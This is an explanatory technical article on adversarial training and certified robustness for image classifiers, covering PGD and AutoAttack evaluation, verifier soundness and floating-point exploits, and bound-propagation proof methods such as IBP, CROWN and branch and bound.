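# Certified defences and dynamic-epsilon adversarial training

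## Standard adversarial training and where it falls short

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to keep its answers correct when someone deliberately alters the input. Researchers have developed it mostly on image classifiers and measured it mostly on a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 has photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand.

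Adversarial training exists because a small perturbation can change an ordinary classifier's output while the image looks the same to a person, a problem Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes one ordinary network for comparison. It labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but 0.0% after an attacker perturbs them.

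### Norms and budgets

Any claim about robustness depends on what the attacker may do, and researchers call the set of permitted changes the threat model. They usually define it by limiting the norm of the change, which measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none of them by much. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the set of all images within it is the ε-ball around the original.

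With colour values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, the customary ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, roughly 3% and 1.6% of the full range. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This is a milder threat than the ℓ∞ budget, because changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74.

### The min-max objective and one step of the attack

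Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input the attacker could produce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give the standard objective, which in its averaged form reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

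Here f is the network with weights θ, x is an image with correct label y from the data D, L is the loss, and δ is the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximisation over δ, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over θ. Standard adversarial training uses the same ε for every image in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at the pace that training needs, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a point in the ε-ball, often a random one, and repeats a step that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives, up to notation, as

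$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y))\big)$$

With ε = 8/255, an attacker can move a colour value that is 120/255 in the clean image anywhere between 112/255 and 128/255. If earlier steps have brought it to 127/255 and the gradient there is +0.003, a slightly higher value would raise the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a step of size α = 2/255 moves the value to 129/255. That is 9/255 from the clean value, more than ε allows, so the projection (the "clip" in the formula) sets it back to 128/255. If the gradient were negative, the step would move the value to 125/255 and the projection would leave it unchanged. PGD updates all 3,072 values this way at once, then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats the process.

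The attack uses only the sign of each gradient component because an ℓ∞ budget limits each input value separately. As long as the loss is roughly linear, it rises most when every value moves as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss.

Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, on top of the pass that updates the weights. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one.

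### Why accuracy under attack can only flatter a model

Researchers describe the finished classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it gets right, and its accuracy under attack, the share it still gets right after the attacks that someone tried. But a user would want to know the share it gets right under every permitted change.

An attack that succeeds on an image proves that a harmful change exists. If the attack fails, a harmful change may still lie in a part of the ε-ball, which has 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10, that the search never reached. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because it also counts any images whose harmful changes the attacks missed. Adding another attack can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it.

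PGD can miss adversarial examples because it climbs the loss, a smooth stand-in for classification error, and the point of highest loss need not be a point where the predicted class changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points to evidence that attacks on such stand-ins overestimate robustness, and names this as the motive for AutoAttack, now the common test. AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image passes only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and climb different losses, one (FAB) searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, and one (Square Attack) uses no gradients. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that AutoAttack's makers, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, retested more than 50 published defences in 2020 and found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often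 by more than ten percentage points.

The accuracy AutoAttack measures is also an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues) introduces an attack that lets the perturbation exceed the budget for part of the search, then clips it back to the limit. It beat AutoAttack on 95 of 105 published models with about one thirty-eighth of the forward passes. The margins were small. Measured accuracy on the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model fell from 73.71% to 73.59%, and the largest drops among the leading CIFAR-10 models were between half a percentage point and one point.

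In one of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, on a CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack left 67.31% of the 10,000 test images correctly classified and the new attack left 67.21%. The new attack fooled the network on 15 images that AutoAttack had missed, but it missed 5 that AutoAttack had found, so the two together leave 67.16%. On another network, the new attack found 18 extra images. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 with 100 different random seeds, and it failed every time on 10 of them, so bad luck in the search does not explain the whole difference.

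AutoAttack may well be accurate to within a fraction of a point for plain adversarially trained networks, but it clearly overestimates the robustness of some others. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached on each model, and for some entries this is well below the AutoAttack figure. One defence that adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust network fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when evaluators reused perturbations made against the original network. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The benchmark's paper, *RobustBench*, invites such tailored attacks, partly to stop new defences from adapting to AutoAttack.

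However many attacks fail, they don't set a lower limit on the share of safe images, which could be below the measured share by an unknown amount. Only a proof that covers the whole ε-ball can rule out such a gap, and these proofs are the basis of certified accuracy.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but not the clean accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that figure for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboards. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary ("vanilla") model from that of the robust model, and most of the work is in choosing the ordinary model.

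Robust models can be compared with the best ordinary model on each dataset, but that model may have a far better architecture or far more training data, so the gap may have several causes. Bunzel therefore also matched each robust model by hand with an ordinary network of the same architecture. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, no exact figure existed, so Bunzel used a related network instead. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points, and its last column includes only the exact matches.

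| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

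The matched columns are the right ones for estimating how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, and they show a drop of about eight points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under the ℓ∞ budgets. The CIFAR-100 figure is less reliable, because it changes by 3.5 points when the stand-ins are removed and then rests on ten models. The gaps are probably too small, because many robust models trained on millions of synthetic images, which also raises clean accuracy, while the matched baselines come from published results of ordinary training without them. For ImageNet, Bunzel also took baselines from an older training recipe where a better one was available.

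Robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to. Among robust ImageNet models, mean clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. But the ten most robust ImageNet models still average 13 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ordinary model.

### Where the strongest models stand

The 2018 CIFAR-10 model that made PGD training the standard method has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026, a very large convolutional network called WideResNet-94-16, has 93.68% and 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as number one.

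Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher score, not listed on the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on a mixture of real and synthetic images. It reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. Longer training helped: the same architecture reached 72.17% under attack after 2,000 epochs, and the record run took 10,000.

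Bunzel reports that RobustBench's leading ImageNet model is a transformer with an added filtering step called MeanSparse, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure may be too high. On CIFAR-10, the same filter appeared to raise the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-94-16 from 73.71% to 75.28%, but a tailored attack reduced the filtered network's accuracy to 73.10%, below the unfiltered network's score.

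Wang and colleagues improved robustness by scaling up the model and its training data, reaching 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, where the previous best was 59.6%. Their network has about a billion parameters and saw more than five billion training samples, mostly web images. To reduce the compute needed, they did most of the training on downsized images with a weak attack (one or two PGD steps), then finished with a short phase of three-step attacks at full resolution.

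Without more scale, progress is slow. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a new training signal raised a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.86%. Even the best models have a worst-case error of at least 25% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet, for perturbations that most people would not notice. Worst-case error is the share of images that a model gets wrong, or would get wrong after some permitted change.

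### What a single fixed budget leaves out

The ε-ball only roughly approximates the set of changes that do not matter to a person. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to set it against another classifier, which is about chance, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The images were built to be hard for the models, so these rates don't measure agreement on ordinary photographs. The results show that a network can be stable inside its ε-balls and still have category boundaries where people would not put them.

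Using the same ε for every training image causes another problem. For an image close to another class, 8/255 can be so large that its ε-ball overlaps the ball of an image with a different label, and no classifier can classify every point in both balls correctly. For an image far from any decision boundary, 8/255 can be too small, and the network could have learned to withstand larger perturbations.

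Two lines of work address these faults. Certified defences address the missing guarantee by proving, for a given image, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. Dynamic-epsilon training still uses attacks but varies the budget ε across epochs or images, mainly to recover clean accuracy. It offers no proof, so its results remain upper limits of the kind described above.

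## What a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a proof about one input. Take a classifier N, an input x, a norm and a radius ε. In the definition that Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses for the ℓ2 norm, and which carries over to any other norm, the classifier is robust at x if

$$\forall x':\;\; \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{ArgMax}(N(x'))=\mathrm{ArgMax}(N(x))$$

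N(x) is the network's list of class scores, and ArgMax picks the class with the highest score. The formula means that every input in the ε-ball around x gets the same prediction as x. A certificate proves this for a specific input, norm and radius.

Certifiers usually work with the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Suppose a network scores an image 4.1 for frog, 2.6 for truck, and lower for every other class. The margin is 1.5, and the prediction changes only where a perturbation pushes the margin below zero. An attack searches the ball for such a point. A certifier instead computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, using methods explained in the next section. If the bound is 0.4, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. If it is −0.3, the result is inconclusive, because the smallest margin in the ball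 may be 0.2 and the bound may be loose.

### Sound, complete and probabilistic certificates

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the input really is robust whenever it returns "robust", and complete if it returns "robust" for every robust input. Neither property is very useful alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and, as Szász and colleagues point out, an attack that returns "robust" whenever its search fails is complete, because the search always fails on a robust input. Researchers therefore usually reserve "complete verifier" for a program that is sound and, given enough time, returns "robust" or "not robust" in every case.

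Exact verification can take very long. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Most tools start with a bound that is quick to compute, sound but incomplete, and split the problem into smaller pieces if that bound is inconclusive. They stop at a time limit, so even a complete verifier often returns "unknown" in practice. An incomplete verifier makes a network look less robust than it is, but an unsound one certifies inputs that an attacker can break.

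Certificates also differ in whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. A bound on the network's outputs gives a deterministic certificate. Randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives a certificate that holds with probability at least 1−α, because the certifier estimates the vote from a finite sample. The chance of failure comes from this sampling and does not depend on the attacker's skill. With α = 0.001, a common choice, a run over 10,000 inputs issues at most ten false certificates on average.

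### Two bounds on robust accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier proves safe. If the verifier is sound, each of those images is robust, but other robust images may lack a proof. Accuracy under attack errs in the other direction, so the true figure lies between the two:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

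Take two invented models and 1,000 test images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the unaltered image | 850 | 700 |
| Correct, but the attack succeeds | 250 | 120 |
| Correct, and the attack fails | 600 | 580 |
| Of these, proved safe | 450 | 560 |
| Of these, undecided | 150 | 20 |

Model A's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 45% and its accuracy under attack of 60%, and Model B's lies between 56% and 58%. A has the higher accuracy under attack and B the higher certified accuracy, so either model could be more robust. A's 15-point gap consists of images on which the attack found no harmful change and the verifier found no proof of robustness. The gap reflects uncertainty about A's robustness, not weakness, and a stronger attack or a longer verifier run could shrink it without changing the model's weights.

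Real models differ just as sharply. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained the same architecture in several ways for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Interval bound propagation (IBP) and MTL-IBP are forms of certified training, which lowers a computed bound on the worst-case loss so that a verifier can later prove robustness.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
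|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.67% | ≈0% | 72.41% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The IBP network's true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 points. The PGD network's is known only to lie between about 0% and 72.41%. The lower bound is near zero because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Mao and colleagues stopped there. The PGD network's true robust accuracy is probably close to 72%, since strong attacks seem to estimate it to within a point or so on plain adversarially trained networks, but nobody has proved this.

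How strongly surviving an attack suggests that a network is robust depends on how the network was trained. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points inside the ε-ball and to resist attack everywhere else. They kept 206 inputs with planted counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found. On those inputs, accuracy under attack is 100% but true robust accuracy is zero. The inputs have at most 75 values each, far fewer than a CIFAR-10 image, and nothing in ordinary training encourages such hidden counterexamples.

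A gap between the bounds can also make a ranking unreliable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for two certifiably trained CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, again at 2/255. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won that year's competition, spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images. It proved 66.04% of the images safe for the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the true figure is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider network, it proved 60.28% safe and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true figure is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network may be more robust.

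### One prediction in use, and a statistic over a test set

A certificate for a new image does not require the correct label, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. It proves only that the prediction is stable, so the prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that outputs "frog" for every image has a certificate for every image at every radius, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because the dataset has ten equally large classes.

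Murray distinguishes the certified rate, which is the share of test points with a certificate, from verified robust accuracy, which is the share with a certificate and a correct label. For a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, the figures imply a certified rate of about 46%, while verified robust accuracy is 35.95%. So about 10% of the test images have a valid certificate for a wrong label, and these make up more than a fifth of all certificates.

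A certificate for a single prediction shows that an attacker who can alter the image by at most ε did not change the prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong. Suppose an attacker altered the image within that limit before the classifier received it. The original image then lies within ε of the received one, so a certificate at the received image proves that the classifier would have given the original the same prediction.

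Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a statistic about a labelled test set. On 10,000 images, a figure of 66% carries a sampling error of about one point either way, if future images come from the same source as the test images. If they come from a different source, such as a foggy road or another camera, the figure may not apply at all. A verifier can still run on each new image, and its certificates are as valid as before, but the test set no longer predicts how many images will receive certificates or how many of those certified predictions will be right. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural shifts in the data do not imply. Mao and colleagues found signs that certified training can improve accuracy on shifted data, but this is a measured tendency that no certificate covers.

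### Changes outside the stated norm and radius

A certificate at 2/255 does not cover changes of 3/255. It covers changes measured in another norm only if they also fall inside the certified ball, and in high dimensions this guarantees little in the other norm. An ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.141 on CIFAR-10 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.141 divided by the square root of 3,072, which is 0.0025, or about 0.65/255. That is less than one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image. The same certificate also covers a change of 36/255 to a single colour value, so whether an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ certificate is stronger depends on the attack.

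Many changes that preserve an image's meaning lie far outside the perturbation balls normally used. For example, shifting a picture of a white truck on a dark road one pixel to the left may change the values along the truck's edge by 200/255. People still see the same truck, but a certificate at 8/255 does not cover the shifted picture.

Researchers can certify robustness to other kinds of change if they can enclose the resulting images in a set that a verifier can handle. MetaRoom, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, does this for a moving camera in an indoor scene. Its makers computed the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier checks every image between those limits. These include images that no camera position would produce, so a proof covers more than the motion itself. But the motions are tiny, for example a hundredth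 of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Proving robustness to changes as large as those a robot would meet is much harder.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Rounding happens both when the network runs and when the verifier computes the proof.

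*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) turned this into a systematic attack on MIPVerify, a complete verifier. The attack darkened certified images until they could only just be certified. It then used the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin came closest to zero, and tried random changes of up to 0.0000002 around that point, looking for one where rounding changed the prediction. Jia and Rinard tested 64 images, half from CIFAR-10 and half from MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), with five ways of computing the network's convolutions. The attack worked in 82 of the 320 cases. This is not the rate at which ordinary certificates fail, because the images had been altered to be barely certifiable.

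CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to absorb the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard got a false certificate from it only on a network they had designed to produce one.

Murray tested whether slack in a certifier's bounds protects it from issuing false certificates, using a certifier with especially loose bounds. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) introduced this certifier with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. For three normally trained networks, false certificates turned up only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around every certified test image found none at the usual radii. Murray then added an enormous constant to the neurons in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted it in the output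 layer. The two operations cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false at the standard radius. The same change on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. The search could miss some, so the true counts may be higher.

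Szász and colleagues built networks whose predictions change with the computer that runs them. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above, so that its output depends on the precision or the order of addition, and used that output to alter the network's predictions. One such network labels 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They ran ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks, including several designed to account for rounding in the verifier's own calculation. All ten failed to detect the precision trigger and still certified images, and all ten missed the hardest of the order triggers. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still apply to the network as computed with real numbers.

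The danger from rounding depends on who supplied the weights. It is small, on present evidence, for a user who trained the network and certifies it at 2/255, but it is a real problem for someone who accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it.

Programming errors can also cause false certificates, without any attacker. When Zhou and colleagues ran verifiers on the planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou gave false "robust" answers. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that mishandled some layers averaging neighbouring values, and its developers have since fixed it. Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark at the 2023 verification competition, but the organisers later found those proofs unsound.

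### How verifier authors responded

According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), tools in that year's competition did not have to supply a counterexample when they answered "not robust". When tools disagreed, an answer counted as wrong only if one tool contradicted all the others, and the organisers admitted that the lone tool might be right. By 2025 the competition had adopted a version of SoundnessBench (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Every instance in it has a counterexample, so a tool that claims to prove robustness on one of them probably has a bug.

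The 2026 rules give 10 points for a correct answer and take away 150 for a wrong one. A tool that answers "not robust" must supply a counterexample, which Ladner and colleagues now require to lie exactly inside the permitted set. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so a valid proof and a "counterexample" just outside the ball could both count as correct for the same instance. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers, and five of the thirteen tools gave none.

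Floating-point arithmetic is harder to deal with. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying at a slightly larger radius than needed guarantees nothing, because an adversary can design a network that magnifies the rounding error. They recommend that verifier developers state which implementation of the network their proofs apply to, or restrict weights and activations to coarse steps so that rounding errors disappear. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the computing environment. They add that a deterministic environment would help a great deal, but the verifier would then have to account for every detail of it.

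A few tools do account for rounding in the network. Murray adds a bound on the rounding error to the margin that each input must clear. This lowers verified robust accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% for the MNIST network and from 35.95% to 16.96% for the CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 figure is 27.52% when the certifier also uses measurements from a 64-bit run. Another approach is to check the program code that implements the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that seven general software verifiers, given 15 minutes per task, failed to reach a verdict on most of 912 tasks, and that 3% of all their results were wrong.

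According to Murray, the best-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume real arithmetic throughout, so the certified accuracies that people compare mostly apply to real-number networks. The competition's organisers eventually want every "robust" answer to come with a proof that an independent program can check. Such proofs would expose bugs in verifiers, but they would cover the deployed network only if they also modelled its arithmetic.

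## Proving robustness by bounding a network's outputs

To prove robustness on an image, a verifier must show that the margin stays above zero everywhere in the ε-ball. Most verifiers combine three tools: interval bound propagation, linear relaxation, and branch and bound. An invented network, small enough to work through by hand, illustrates all of them. It has a single input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and a single output:

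$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$$

ReLU(v) is the larger of v and 0, and is the usual nonlinear step in the networks that verifiers handle. A neuron is a ReLU together with the sum that feeds it, so this network has two neurons. If y is the margin, the task is to prove that y is positive for every permitted x.

### Exact verification and why it is hard

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, passing the input on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, outputting 0. If we fix the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function. In the example, ReLU(x+1) is active for every x above −1. ReLU(x) is inactive below 0, where y = x + 1.5, and active above 0, where y = 1.5. The smallest value of y is therefore 0.5, at x = −1, and the network is robust.

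An exact verifier can do the same for a larger network. For each pattern of active and inactive neurons, it solves a linear program, minimising a linear function under linear constraints that describe the ball and the conditions that produce the pattern. Each program is quick to solve, but a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns. The verifier can also give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, with a yes-or-no variable for the state of each neuron. Such a solver rules out many patterns at once, but in the worst case the number left still grows exponentially.

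*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced an exact solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Katz and colleagues also argued that the verification problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the argument and repaired them.

Deciding whether the permitted region contains a harmful input is NP-complete. One half of the proof shows that any "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the harmful input itself as the evidence, but did not show that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive neurons, because a computer can check it by solving a single linear program.

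The other half shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs between 0 and 1:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{j} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_j)$$

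Here s_j adds up the three terms of clause j, counting x for a plain variable and 1−x for a negated one. Two ReLU neurons compute each absolute value. The left-hand sum reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the right-hand sum is then zero only if every clause contains a true term. So y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution, and proving that y stays below n/2 for every input means proving that the formula has no solution.

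This network has one hidden layer and one output, so even very simple networks are hard to verify in the worst case. But Sälzer and Lange also show that verification is fast for any number of inputs if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty comes from the neurons that can switch state.

Many individual cases can still be solved. The 2026 verification competition included 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, written as ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the thirteen tools solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

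### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids patterns altogether. It gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound and passes these through the network layer by layer. If the values v entering a layer lie between l and u, the layer's output Wv + b lies within

$$W\,\frac{l+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2}$$

where |W| is the weight matrix with all signs made positive. The centre of the interval goes through the layer as usual, and the half-width grows with the size of the weights. A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval. The total cost is roughly that of two ordinary passes through the network.

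In the example, x+1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x+1) does too. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. These intervals give y a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails even though the true minimum is 0.5.

IBP fails here because it treats the two neurons as independent. For y to reach −0.5, ReLU(x+1) would have to be 0, which requires x = −1, while ReLU(x) would have to be 1, which requires x = 1. Both neurons depend on the same x, so this can't happen, but separate intervals don't capture that dependence. Mao and colleagues note that the error grows exponentially with depth, so the final interval of a deep network not trained for IBP is usually far too wide to prove anything. IBP remains important because networks can be trained to keep these intervals narrow, as the next section explains.

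### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the link between neurons by bounding each one with a straight line in its input, where IBP would use a constant. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give the version used by CROWN, and note that another well-known method, DeepPoly, is mathematically identical. If a neuron's input v lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

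$$\lambda v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. CROWN sets the slope λ of the lower line to 0 or 1, whichever fits more closely. A neuron whose input can't change sign needs no approximation, because it is already linear.

In the example, ReLU(x+1) equals x+1 throughout. For ReLU(x), l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x+1)/2. The output subtracts ReLU(x), so a lower bound on y needs this upper line:

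$$y \;\ge\; (x+1) - \frac{x+1}{2} + 0.5 \;=\; \frac{x}{2} + 1$$

On the interval from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 0.5, so the proof succeeds. The bound is exact because the upper line touches the ReLU at the point where y is smallest.

For a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the margin. At each layer it replaces every ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the ReLU's weight in the margin, until only a linear function a·x + c of the image x remains. The minimum of this function over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries.

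CROWN needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines, and it gets them by running the same backward calculation for each layer, so its computation grows with the square of the depth. A variant, CROWN-IBP, takes these inner bounds from IBP and runs this calculation only for the final output, so its computation grows in proportion to depth. Balauca and colleagues score tightness by adding up certified accuracy over a range of radii, and report 0.55 for IBP, 1.68 for CROWN-IBP and 2.93 for DeepPoly.

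CROWN isn't always tighter than IBP. For a ReLU neuron whose input lies between −1 and 2, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 1, which allows an output of −1, while IBP gives the correct lower limit of 0. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and α-CROWN searches for the best one by gradient ascent. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 has a minimum of 0.5, at x = 0. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −0.5, and a slope of ½ gives exactly 0.5.

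### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an undecided problem and bounds each part separately. Each part covers fewer cases, so its bounds are tighter. The verifier discards the parts it proves safe and splits the others again, while an attack searches for an adversarial input.

Splitting the example's input range at x = 0 is enough to make IBP succeed. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x+1) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x) is 0, so y is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x+1) is at least 1 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is also at least 0.5. The true minimum on the right half is 1.5, so IBP's bound is still loose there, but it proves that y is positive.

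A verifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. Input splits work well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split neurons. This creates two branches, one where a chosen neuron is active and one where it is inactive. The cut at x = 0 splits both the input and the neuron, because ReLU(x) changes state there. Deep inside a network, "this neuron is inactive" is a condition on an internal sum, and the bounding method has to take it into account. β-CROWN extends CROWN to do this.

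Once every neuron in a part has a fixed state, the network is linear on that part and the verifier can compute the exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete, given enough time.

### Unstable neurons

A neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the ε-ball. In the example, ReLU(x) is unstable and ReLU(x+1) is stable. Which neurons are unstable depends on the image, and a larger ball makes more of them unstable.

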